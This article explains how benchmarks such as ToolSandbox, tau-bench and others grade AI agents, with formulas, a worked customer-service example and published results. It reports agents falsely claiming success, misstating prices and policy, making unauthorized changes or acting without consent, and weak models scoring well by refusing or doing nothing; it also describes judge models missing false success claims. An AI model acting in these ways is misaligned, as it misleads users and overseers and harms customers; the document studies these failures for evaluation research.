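Milestone-based grading gives credit for events during a run, so it can distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that never started. Lu and colleagues at Apple built ToolSandbox around this method. The benchmark has 1,032 test scenarios and 34 tools for messages, contacts, reminders, phone settings and lookups such as the weather. A language model plays the user.

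### Matching a run to its milestones

The milestones of a task form a directed acyclic graph. An arrow from one milestone to another means the first must happen before the second, and no path of arrows leads back to the milestone where it started. If no path connects two milestones, they can happen in either order.

ToolSandbox saves a snapshot of the databases and the dialogue at every turn. After the run, the grader compares the milestones with the snapshots and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then assigns a snapshot to each milestone in whichever way gives the highest average similarity without breaking the order of the graph:

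score_M+ = max over f of (1/m) × Σ sim(vᵢ, f(vᵢ))

Here *m* is the number of milestones, vᵢ is one milestone, and f(vᵢ) is the snapshot assigned to it. The maximum is taken over every assignment *f* that respects the order, so the agent gets the highest score the graph allows for its run.

In the task of texting from a phone without service, the grader would match the four milestones as follows to a run in which the agent discovers the problem only when the message fails:

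| Event in the run | Milestone it matches |
|---|---|
| The agent looks up the recipient | Contact search with the correct arguments |
| The agent calls the sending tool and gets an error | None, because service has to be on first |
| The agent switches cellular service on | Cellular setting is on |
| The agent calls the sending tool again | Sending call with the correct arguments, after the search and the change of setting |
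| The message appears in the database | Right text to the right number, after the sending call |

All four milestones match fully, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. The failed attempt does not lower the score. If the agent had stopped after finding the contact and switching service on, the score would have been (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

The individual matches can also show where a run went wrong. In one run that Lu and colleagues print, GPT-4o ran out of turns before finishing the task. The milestones show that it had dealt with the phone's settings and requested its current location, so it had understood the problem but worked too slowly. The score ignores efficiency, but ToolSandbox reports the number of turns separately.

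### How similar is similar enough

Designers choose a similarity measure for each field that a milestone mentions. A setting such as cellular service must match exactly. The grader compares tool calls by structure, including the tool's name and arguments. It compares message text using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

The grader combines the scores of a record's fields by taking their geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. Suppose the expected message is "I will be late tonight" and the agent sends "I will be late" to the right phone number. All four of the agent's words appear in the expected message, which has five, so the ROUGE-L score is about 0.89. The phone number scores 1, so the record's similarity is √(1 × 0.89), or about 0.94. If the other milestones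 match fully, the run scores about 0.99.

If the agent sends the same text to a wrong number, the record scores √(0 × 0.89) = 0, where an ordinary average would have given it 0.44. The sending call has the wrong number too, so the run gets credit only for the contact search and the change of setting. Its score is 0.5, the same as for an agent that gave up before sending anything.

ROUGE-L measures overlap in word sequence, not meaning. The message "I will not be late tonight" contains all five expected words in order and scores about 0.91, slightly more than the shorter, true message. Loose text matching avoids some false failures, but it can give high scores to messages that no user would accept.

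Some measures compare a snapshot with an earlier milestone as well as the current one. The guardrail similarity checks whether anything in a chosen database changed between two milestones. It works like the no-other-change check in Agent-Diff, but covers only the database and the part of the run that the designers select. Another measure checks whether the agent used the output of an earlier tool call in a later one. Designers can use this to track a value they could not know in advance, such as the current time.

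### Forbidden events

Forbidden events have their own graph, and the grader matches them to the run in the same way. If score_M− is the resulting similarity, the final score is

score = score_M+ × I(score_M− = 0)

where I is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the designers of the messaging task forbid any message to a second person. An agent that sends the right text to the right contact and then copies in a colleague gets 1 × 0 = 0. One that only finds the contact and switches service on, but also texts the colleague, gets 0.5 × 0 = 0.

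The condition requires a similarity of exactly zero, so even a weak match with a forbidden event cancels the score. If designers forbid a message with certain wording and compare messages to it by ROUGE-L alone, a harmless message that shares one word with it would count as a violation. An exact condition, such as a call to a particular tool, is safer than loose text matching.

### An average similarity is not a pass rate

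ToolSandbox reports the average score over its scenarios, including partial credit, so the average is not the percentage of tasks completed. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 paper, scored 73.0. An agent would average 75 if it scored 1 on half of its runs and 0.5 on the rest. It would also average 75 if it scored 0.75 on every run, although it may never have finished a task.

Some questions require a threshold between success and failure. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, wanted to know which ToolSandbox scenarios an agent failed without a memory of past tool use but completed with one, which an average similarity cannot show. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) scores agents by the share of subgoals they achieve and applies a threshold to that score. Setting the threshold at 1 counts only runs that achieve every subgoal. On ToolSandbox,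 the same threshold would fail the agent that left out "tonight". A threshold of 0.7 would pass that agent, but would also pass a run that missed one milestone in four. Converting these scores into a pass rate therefore requires choosing which error to accept. Unconverted scores should not be averaged with pass rates.

Newer models do not score much higher. In *DynSTEER*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four recent models from DeepSeek and Qwen on 509 ToolSandbox scenarios, and they scored between 73.6 and 78.8 with the benchmark's own grader. Agents improved far more on tau-bench over roughly the same period, so some of the missing points may reflect wording, unlisted routes or mistakes by the simulated user. Lu and colleagues found such user mistakes in about 8% of runs. The comparison is only suggestive, because Shi and colleagues used about half of the scenarios and a different model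 to play the user.

### Progress undone and routes not listed

Each milestone's term in the formula depends only on the snapshot that the grader assigned to it, so later events can't lower that term. If an agent creates the reminder a user asked for and then deletes it, mistaking it for a duplicate, the milestone "the reminder exists" still matches the earlier snapshot, and the run can score 1 even though the user has no reminder.

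Designers can prevent this by adding a milestone that requires the reminder to exist after the agent's last change. They can also add a guardrail that forbids changes to the reminder database between the reminder's creation and a later milestone. Both remedies require someone to anticipate the problem, whereas comparing final databases would catch the deletion automatically.

Keeping credit for lost progress is sometimes the right choice. *EviCraft* (2026), a test of agents that play Minecraft, has 22 survival milestones, and each stays confirmed even if the agent later uses up or loses the item. Players use up materials to make better tools, so a check of the final inventory would miss much of what an agent achieved. The final state matters more for a calendar or a bank account.

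The formula can also penalize a good run. Suppose the agent finds the recipient's number in an old text message instead of searching the contacts. It switches service on and sends the right message, but no snapshot matches the contact search, so the score is (1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75 even though the user got what they asked for.

ToolSandbox reduces this problem by checking the database for most changes, rather than the tool calls that made them. Lookups and calculations don't change the database, so their milestones usually name a tool. For example, 56 milestones involve the unit conversion tool and 24 involve the tool that finds a place's coordinates. Lu and colleagues say that agents may work out such values themselves, and observed that larger models tend to recall the coordinates of famous places. An agent that recalls them correctly loses credit wherever the lookup is a milestone.

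A step should therefore be a milestone only if a run without it would be wrong. An identity check before a booking change meets this test, and a contact search usually does not. The customer service steps that most need milestones are mandatory confirmation and authentication, which Lu and colleagues list among the problems ToolSandbox leaves out.

### Weak models that scored well by doing nothing

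In 224 of the scenarios, which Lu and colleagues call Insufficient Information, the designers withheld a tool that the task needs, and the agent should recognize that it can't do what the user wants. In one scenario the agent would need the current time, which no tool provides, so the designers forbade any call to the tool that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored 0.

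Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored highest in this category in 2024, at 76.8 against GPT-4o's 42.0. But it scored only 9.5 on tasks that required several tool calls, where GPT-4o scored 80.1. Mistral-7B often failed to recognize when a task called for a tool and wrote program code instead, which left it few chances to make a forbidden call. Lu and colleagues write that the result "should be considered a side effect instead of a positive outcome". The do-nothing agent on tau-bench's airline tasks also gained points by not calling tools.

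The Insufficient Information scenarios had a large effect on the overall scores. Every other scenario needs either one tool call or several, so the published category averages are enough to recalculate the totals without Insufficient Information. That category supplied more than half of Mistral-7B's overall score of 29.8. Without it, Mistral-7B falls to about 17 and GPT-4o rises to about 82. Gemini 1.5 Pro leads Claude 3 Haiku by 60.4 to 54.9 overall, but trails it by about 56 to 59 on the tasks that an agent can complete.

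These models are long out of date, but a current agent that refuses too readily would gain in the same way. It would be better to pair each impossible task with a solvable version, and give credit for declining only if the agent completes the solvable one, than to drop the impossible tasks, which would hide agents that invent missing information. ToolSandbox already has much of the material for this, because many of its impossible scenarios are solvable ones with a tool removed.

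### Other rules for partial credit

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, test agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company. They divide each task into checkpoints worth different numbers of points, and reserve half of the score for finishing everything:

S_partial = 0.5 × (Result / Total) + 0.5 × S_full

Result is the number of points the agent earned, Total is the number available, and S_full is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In one task, worth 8 points, an agent has to move unfinished issues to the next work period, notify the people responsible, measure how much of the code the tests cover, share a report, and revise it after feedback. An agent that earned 4 points got 0.5 × 4/8 + 0 = 0.25. An agent with 7 points would get about 0.44, and earning the eighth point would raise its score to 1.

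The best agent in that paper completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Under the formula, these two figures together imply that it earned about 48% of the available points on average, and about 26% on the tasks it did not complete. Most of the tasks it failed were therefore not close to completion.

Xu and colleagues also address unlisted routes. If a correct final product gets no credit because an evaluator misjudged an intermediate step, their scoring framework gives it full credit. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) builds on the same system and awards "make-good" credit, so a correct final spreadsheet also earns the checkpoint for reading the inputs. Such credit suits steps that matter only because they lead to the product. It would be a mistake for a required authorization, because a correct product does not show that the agent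 obtained one.

In *AgentBoard*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a progress rate for household tasks, games, websites and tools. With *K* subgoals, the progress rate at step *t* is

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σ f(sᵢ, g_k)

where sᵢ is the state at step *i*, g_k is a subgoal, and *f* is 1 if the state matches the subgoal and 0 if it does not. When an agent has to put a clean egg in the microwave, the subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the rate from 0 to 0.25. The rate can never fall, because it is the highest value so far, so AgentBoard also keeps credit for progress that the agent later undoes. For tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet, Ma and colleagues replace the subgoals with a direct measure of how closely the best state so far resembles the goal.

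Each AgentBoard task with subgoals has only one sequence of them. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of the original problems to ensure this, much as tau-bench's designers rewrote instructions that allowed several outcomes. They also had four people rate the progress of 60 runs in each of eight environments, and these ratings correlated with the automatic progress rate at above 0.95 in every environment. The raters also wrote the paper, so the result shows that the formula matches their own idea of progress, not necessarily a user's.

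Ma and colleagues argue that progress rate separates models better than success rate does. This was true of weak models. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had success rates of 2.1% and 3.9%, too close to distinguish them clearly, but progress rates of 18.9% and 24.6%. On the online shopping tasks, success rate separated the models better. GPT-4 and the much weaker Vicuna-13b had similar progress rates, 76.5% and 73.3%, but success rates of 39.0% and 21.9%. Partial credit helps most when nearly every run fails, and it can hide large differences in how often agents finish.

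For this reason *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from XLANG Lab, reports both figures but treats full completion as the main one. At its launch in June 2026, the best agent had an average partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high. The benchmark checks only the final state, using about 27 checkpoints per task in no fixed order. These checkpoints are closer to assertions with partial credit than to ToolSandbox's milestones, and a step that the agent undid earns nothing unless it left some trace in that state.

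### The cost of writing milestones

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing milestones takes deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision, which makes the benchmark hard to expand. One expert wrote each scenario and another tried to complete it in the agent's place. The team then tested the milestones on several models in at least four rounds. They saved work by reusing milestones for different phrasings of the same request, and kept the number of tools small enough for one person to know well.

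Building TheAgentCompany took 20 people about 3,000 hours in total, or roughly 17 hours per task, although this includes preparing data and set-up scripts as well as writing checkpoints. Its tasks are also longer than ToolSandbox's.

Language models can now do some of this work. Shi and colleagues had a model draft up to six milestone graphs from the task description and tool list, then kept the milestones that appeared in most of the valid drafts. They compared the results with graphs that ToolSandbox's experts wrote. For the tools that a run should use, 84% of the model's choices were in the expert graphs, and the model found 82% of the experts' choices. For forbidden events, the figures were 92% and 75%.

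The missing quarter of forbidden events matters more than the missing milestones, because omitting one of four milestones changes a score by at most a few tenths, while omitting a forbidden event can change it from 0 to 1. A team that uses generated milestones should therefore have someone who knows the tools write the forbidden events, or at least check the model's list for omissions.

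## The same seven runs under all three graders

Each grader misses faults that another would catch, which is easiest to see when all three grade the same runs. The task and runs here are invented, but the shop's rules come from the retail policy in the 2024 tau-bench paper.

A customer wants to cancel order 1, a lamp that has not shipped. She also wants to return a kettle from order 2, with the refund going to the card she paid with, and asks how much she will get back, which is $54.04. The agent must first identify her by her email address, or by her name and zip code. Before making any change, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes". It must also record one of two reasons for the cancellation, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". Both are true, and the customer doesn't mind which one it records.

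A run is correct if the customer got what she asked for, nothing else changed, and the agent followed the policy. Three of the seven runs (43%) meet all three conditions.

The graders work as follows:

- Database equality compares the final database with the one that run A produces, and searches the agent's messages for "54.04".
- The assertions require that order 1 is cancelled, that order 2 shows a return of the kettle to the right card, and that the messages contain "54.04".
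- The milestones are that the agent identified the customer, got her confirmation, cancelled order 1, requested the return and told her the amount. Each is worth a fifth of the score.

| Run | What the agent does | Correct? | Database equality | Assertions | Milestone score | Milestones, full marks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows the policy and records "no longer needed" | Yes | Pass | Pass | 1 | Pass |
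| B | Does the same but looks up the orders in a different sequence | Yes | Pass | Pass | 1 | Pass |
| C | Makes both changes without asking for confirmation | No | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) | 0.8 | Fail |
| D | Follows the policy but also changes the customer's default address | No | Fail | Pass (wrong) | 1 | Pass (wrong) |
| E | Identifies the customer, gets her confirmation, cancels order 1 and stops | No | Fail | Fail | 0.6 | Fail |
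| F | Follows the policy and records "ordered by mistake" | Yes | Fail (wrong) | Pass | 1 | Pass |
| G | Does everything, then withdraws the return by mistake | No | Fail | Fail | 1 | Pass (wrong) |
| Score | | 43% | 43% | 71% | 91% | 71% |

### Why each wrong verdict occurs

Run C passes two graders because a missing confirmation doesn't change the shop's records. This also happens on real benchmarks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) audited 1,368 retail runs on tau2-bench and found two that received full reward even though the agent changed an address without first getting confirmation. None of the benchmark's retail assertions checks for confirmation.

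An older experiment suggests the same thing. When tau-bench's designers removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, while its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. They attribute the small retail drop to the retail rules being close to common sense. The grader may also have contributed, because an agent can break the rules on identification and confirmation and still pass if the final database is correct. Many airline rules, by contrast, determine which changes are allowed, so breaking them alters the database.

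Run F fails database equality because one field, the reason for the cancellation, differs from the reference. The other two graders pass it because neither checks that field.

Run D passes the assertions because they check only the two orders, and it gets full marks on the milestones because they list only what must happen. Database equality detects the changed address even though nobody anticipated the change.

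Run G gets full marks on the milestones because the return existed for part of the run. The other two graders check only the final state, when the return was gone.

Each pass-or-fail grader therefore gets five of the seven runs right, but their scores are 43%, 71% and 71%. Database equality matches the true figure only because its false pass on run C offsets its false failure on run F. The assertions and the full-marks rule both score 71%, but the assertions pass C and fail G while the full-marks rule does the reverse. The milestone mean of 91% is higher than any pass rate because runs C and E add 1.4 points to the total without completing the task properly.

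The example has one run for each kind of fault, so its percentages don't show how often real graders err. Measuring that requires grading the same real runs in several ways. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, did this with 555 customer service and sales tasks. Each task has its own set of checks, which can include required actions, their order, the reply and the final records, and a run must pass them all. For the four systems they rescored, checking only the reply gave success rates 10.5 to 11 points higher than applying every check. The best eight of their sixteen systems are less than 3 points apart, so the choice of checks affects a score much more than the choice among those eight systems.

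One run, in which an agent put through a $15.50 checkout twice, shows why several checks are necessary. The run passed the checks on the reply, the required actions and their order. The error showed up only in the final records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

### Repairing the graders

Adding a second reference state, with "ordered by mistake" as the reason, makes database equality correctly pass run F. But the score rises to 57%, further from the true success rate, because the wrong failure on run F no longer offsets the false pass on run C. Adding a check for confirmation then fails run C, which makes all seven verdicts correct.

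Zhu and colleagues recommend including every final state that a successful agent could reach. That is easy when only two reasons are acceptable. But if a task leaves five independent choices open, each with two acceptable options, it has 2⁵ = 32 correct databases, and assertions become more practical.

To fail run D, the assertions need a check that nothing else changed. This check must exclude the two orders, because otherwise it would treat the recorded reason as an unexplained change and fail run F. With that exclusion, the check lowers the score from 71% to 57%. Adding the confirmation check lowers it to 43% and makes every verdict correct.

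Leaving out the two orders means the grader would miss unwanted changes within them, such as a new delivery address for order 2. A stricter approach is to assert that the reason is one of the two allowed values and use Agent-Diff's full check that nothing else changed.

Tests can also miss extra copies of a requested change. In an AppWorld task that Abrich examined, an agent must ask coworkers to pay their share of a dinner. The tests passed a run that sent one coworker the same request twice, because they matched requests to people without counting the requests. Abrich found the same gap in a task about a song queue. With one added assertion in each set about the number of new records, the tests rejected all six duplicate runs and still passed the six correct ones.

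Making the address change a forbidden event in the milestone grader reduces run D's score to zero. The mean falls from 91% to 77%, and the share of runs with full marks falls from 71% to 57%. Run G still gets full marks. If the return must also still be on record at the end, run G drops to 0.8, the mean falls to 74%, and only the three correct runs get full marks.

| Grader | Runs that pass | Pass rate | Wrong verdicts left |
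|---|---|---|---|
| Database equality | A, B, C | 43% | C, F |
| With a second reference state | A, B, C, F | 57% | C |
| With a confirmation check as well | A, B, F | 43% | None |
| Assertions | A, B, C, D, F | 71% | C, D |
| With a limited no-other-change check | A, B, C, F | 57% | C |
| With a confirmation check as well | A, B, F | 43% | None |
| Milestones, full marks only | A, B, D, F, G | 71% | D, G |
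| With the address change forbidden | A, B, F, G | 57% | G |
| With the return still on record at the end | A, B, F | 43% | None |

The confirmation check is harder to write than the table suggests. A program can easily find the call that cancelled the order and check that the customer sent a message before it, but it is harder to decide whether that message agreed to the right changes. A search for "yes" would reject "go ahead" and accept "yes, but wait until Friday". The designers can have a judge model decide this one question, or have the customer approve changes through a tool that leaves a record.

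Milestone grading can also miss timing errors. Suppose the agent cancels the order first and asks for confirmation afterwards. If the milestone is "order 1 has the status cancelled", the run still gets full marks, because the status persists and matches a snapshot taken after the customer's reply. The milestone should be the cancellation call itself, which happens at a single moment.

### Choosing a scheme

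The three repaired graders produce the same verdicts because each now includes checks from the others. The choice of scheme matters most for faults that nobody anticipated.

Database equality is the best starting point when the request and the policy together determine every field that should change. It caught runs D, E and G without anyone having to predict an address change or a withdrawn return. Designers can list every acceptable result if there are only a few, but they should use assertions if there are many or if the result includes free text that agents may word differently.

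Assertions then need a check that nothing else changed wherever an agent could damage records that someone relies on. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and support ticket tasks, and graded separately whether the agent reached the goal and whether the user had authorized every change. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% also contained an unauthorized change. That figure includes ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before changing anything and the goal counts as reached whatever the agent does. On clear requests the figure was 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often runs like D occur.

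The check can also distinguish between models that reach the goal about equally often. In the same experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of all its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

When the order of steps or the customer's consent matters, the grader has to examine the run as well as the result, but only for steps that every correct run must include. Anthropic's example refund task, for instance, requires the agent to call an identity check.

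Such a step should be a condition for passing, not one milestone among several. An agent that never asked for confirmation but did everything else would average 80% on the five milestones. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) applies the stricter rule to finance tasks for construction companies. The agent should prepare any payment and wait for a person's approval. The payment tools record what the agent tried to do without moving any money, and an agent that goes ahead without approval fails even if the payment was correct.

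Checking only for violations is not enough either. On the 165 *CRM-Agent-Bench* tasks with an explicit prohibition, agents avoided every forbidden action or change in 91.2% of runs but passed all the checks in only 66.8%.

Partial credit is useful when a developer needs to know how far an agent got. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several parts, such as the one in run E, where a developer learns more from the score of 0.6 than from a fail. But the customer still has her kettle and has to contact the shop again.

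*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long command-line tasks, lets designers give some subtasks more weight than others:

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

Here rₖ is the score on subtask *k*, between 0 and 1, and wₖ is its weight. The weights are equal by default, but designers can raise the weight of the final goal. If the return in the kettle task had a weight of 3 and the other milestones a weight of 1, run E's score would fall from 0.6 to 3/7, or 0.43. But run C's score would rise from 0.8 to 6/7, or 0.86, because the confirmation it lacks would count for less. Weighting changes how much each milestone adds to the measure of finished work, but it can't disqualify a run for a missing consent.

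Keeping partial credit separate from the pass rate is safer. Shepard and Salimans do this by tracking how close agents come to finishing without counting it in the score.

For the kettle task, a sensible grader would combine assertions that accept either reason, a check that nothing else changed, and a check that identification and confirmation came before the changes. It would report the milestone scores separately to show where the failed runs stopped.

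## Runs that reach the right state by a wrong path

In run C of the kettle example, the agent never asked for confirmation but left the shop's records correct. Other path-dependent failures involve what the agent told someone, what it did and then undid, or what it never looked up. Cao and colleagues print transcripts of tau-bench runs that earned full reward despite such faults. Four of the examples below come from those transcripts, and the reversed address change is invented.

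| Fault | Example | Why the run can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Missing consent | A customer agrees to pay $69 for an upgrade, and the agent charges $209 | The reference state contains the upgrade at its real price |
| Claim that the records contradict | The agent says a flight leaves at 5 pm, although the tool returned 11 pm | The agent booked the right flight |
| Harmful state, later reversed | The agent changes a delivery address to a wrong one, then changes it back | The final address is correct, even if a parcel left in between |
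| Effect outside the graded database | A note to a human colleague describes a regular member as a Gold member | The note is not in the database |
| Unsupported result | The agent declines to cancel a trip after looking at a different one | The right trip could not be cancelled either |

The note about the Gold member could lead a colleague to pay compensation that the airline did not owe. The customer had falsely claimed Gold status while complaining about a delay, and the agent had retrieved a profile that listed the customer as "regular".

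In the last example, the customer had five reservations and wanted to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to New York. The agent opened three of the reservations and mistook a trip from Newark to Orlando for the right one. It then transferred him to a human because part of that trip had already taken place. The run passed because the benchmark's target state was an unchanged database.

### Auditing the whole run

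Cao and colleagues, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, developed procedure-aware evaluation to find such faults. It assesses each run on four axes:

- Utility is success according to the benchmark's own grader.
- Efficiency covers turns, time, tokens, tool calls and redundant steps.
- Interaction quality covers how well the agent served the customer, including whether it respected their wishes and answered their questions.
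- Procedural integrity covers whether the agent's actions followed the policy and its statements were true.

Procedural integrity consists of four checks, each of which compares two parts of the run:

| Check | What it compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Actions and policy | Changing a destination when the policy forbids it |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy and the policy itself | Inventing a 48-hour free cancellation period |
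| Execution consistency | Claims about actions and actual tool calls | Agreeing to transfer the customer, then not doing so |
| Data faithfulness | Statements and tool results | Quoting $282 when the tool results add up to $542 |

A stricter measure of success, called gated utility, combines these checks with two from interaction quality:

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is 1 if tau-bench passed the run and 0 otherwise. The next four factors are the integrity checks in the order of the table. I_intent is 1 if the agent respected the customer's wishes, and I_qf is 1 if it answered every question or explained why it could not. Any violation makes the product 0, so the run with the $209 charge falls from 1 to 0. The formula does not include efficiency.

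Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on every airline and retail task, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. They call a run that passes tau-bench but fails the gate a "corrupt success".

| Model and domain | Success | Gated success | Successes with a violation | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
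| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The reported range of 27% to 78% therefore reflects differences between models. In retail, gating also reverses the ranking of Kimi and Mistral, so which one appears better depends on the measure.

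GPT-5 judged the violations from the policy, the task's annotated answer and the full transcript. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 of its assessments and agreed with 89%. They also reviewed all 131 airline runs that it classed as corrupt successes, and confirmed 94% to 95% of them for each model. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's airline figure only from 27% to 25%.

These checks provide little evidence about violations the judge missed, because the full review covered only flagged runs. GPT-5 also judged its own runs. If it tends to miss its own kinds of mistake, part of its lead over the other two models comes from the judging.

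The gate counts all violations equally, so misstating a baggage allowance disqualifies a run just as overcharging a customer does. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. A few confirmed cases were not the agent's fault, because the simulated customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, leaving the agent no turn in which to act. The percentages measure how often a strict auditor finds at least one fault, and the share of runs with serious harm must be lower.

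The models also failed in different ways. These are the shares of each model's violations in the airline runs:

| Violation | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the policy | 35% | 30% | 24% |
| Misstated the policy | 30% | 48% | 26% |
| Misstated data | 5% | 17% | 28% |
| Claims and actions did not match | 19% | 2% | 15% |
| Ignored a wish or question | 11% | 2% | 6% |

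False statements about policy or data account for 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. A confirmation check would miss nearly all of these statements. A program can compare quoted prices and times with tool results, but it usually takes a judge model or a person to decide whether the agent described a refund rule correctly.

### False claims on failed runs

Advani calls failed runs in which the agent claimed success "false successes". They cannot overlap with corrupt successes, because corrupt successes have a reward of 1 and false successes a reward of 0. The same false statement can still appear in both. If the agent falsely announces a refund, the run is a false success when the task required the refund and can be a corrupt success when it did not. The rates also have different denominators, since Cao and colleagues report corrupt successes as a share of passed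 runs and Advani reports false successes as a share of failed runs.

The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen often explained why a request should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani tested whether five judge models could identify false successes on tau2-bench. Their scores are AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification. On AppWorld, three judges saw only the sequence of tool calls and had to tell false successes from failures that the agent admitted. The best scored 0.54.

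Confident language seems to have skewed the judges' ratings. On tau2-bench, the judges tended to rate runs in which the agent admitted failure as less complete than runs in which it falsely claimed success. A monitoring system built on such a judge would send the admitted failures for review and let the false claims of success through.

A simple classifier trained on the wording of labelled runs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Its score fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so each new domain would need labelled examples.

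Advani also reports that when each method flagged a tenth of the runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have found at most about 22% of the false successes in its test runs by flagging a tenth of them. The AUROC figures are a fairer comparison, and the classifier still does better on them.

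Advani assumes that every passed run was a real success, but the audit by Cao and colleagues contradicts this. Some of the judges' apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

### Harmless failures and damaging ones

A pass rate treats all failed runs alike, although some leave the records untouched and others cause damage. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of failure. It tested six agents on 28 tasks in Windows programs, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records. Each run started on a fresh virtual machine, and automated checks afterwards examined the files, database or returned values.

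The result depends on whether the agent reported success and whether the final state was acceptable. A "valid success" is a correctly finished task, and a "valid failure" is an unfinished one with no unwanted changes. In an "invalid success", the agent reports completion but the result is wrong. In an "invalid failure", it does not finish and leaves unwanted changes. The share of valid successes and valid failures together is called atomicity. With instructions written by experts, the results were:

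| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure | Atomicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 85.7% | 0% | 7.1% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.6% | 82.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 64.3% |

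GPT-5.4 scored 100% on atomicity but finished only one task. An agent that did nothing would also score 100%, so atomicity is useful only alongside the share of finished tasks. Each agent attempted each task once under these instructions, so one run changes a score by 3.6 points and the differences among the three Claude models mean little.

Kimi finished 12 tasks and got 10 wrong. If repairing each of those 10 took more than 1.2 times as long as doing a task by hand, using Kimi would save no time. That estimate is rough, because some invalid successes are wrong answers to lookup questions and leave no record to repair. Others leave errors in the database that are easy to miss. One agent reported adding a patient and returned plausible details, but it had saved the insurance number as 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

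### The first failing call

The final state also does not show how much trial and error came before it. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) records the first tool call in each run that could not be carried out, for example because it used an identifier that did not exist. A program checks each call against the tool's requirements and the current state, without a judge model. It accepts any workable sequence, so an agent does not have to follow a reference path.

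The overall success rate is then

P(success) = q × s + (1 − q) × r

where *q* is the share of runs without a failing call, *s* is the success rate among those runs, and *r* is the success rate among the rest.

Rezaeian and colleagues tested three models and four agent designs on 564 tasks from three benchmarks, a total of 6,768 runs. In one condition, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick followed an unchecked plan in 200 runs. All 10 runs without a failing call succeeded, as did 138 of the 190 runs with at least one. The success rate in this condition was 74%, and 93% of the successes came after a failing call.

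GPT-5.4 succeeded on 94% of the same tasks whether or not a verifier checked its plan first. The verifier raised the share of runs without a failing call from 47% to 94%. This benefit did not clearly carry over to tau3-bench's airline and retail tasks, possibly because customers' replies make the plan outdated.

Failing calls are often harmless, like the ToolSandbox agent's first attempt to send a text without phone service, while a call that cancels the wrong order may run without error. These measures help a developer who pays for each call or wants a more predictable agent, but they do not identify harmful states that the agent later reversed. To find those, a grader has to inspect every change made during the run, as ToolSandbox's guardrail does for a chosen database.

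### Effects that last beyond the run

The state at the end of a run may still change. If a payment service accepts a request and processes it a minute later, a grader that checks immediately will find no payment. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, argue that a run's grade is final only when nothing still in progress could change it. They also argue that runs count as separate attempts only if one cannot affect the next.

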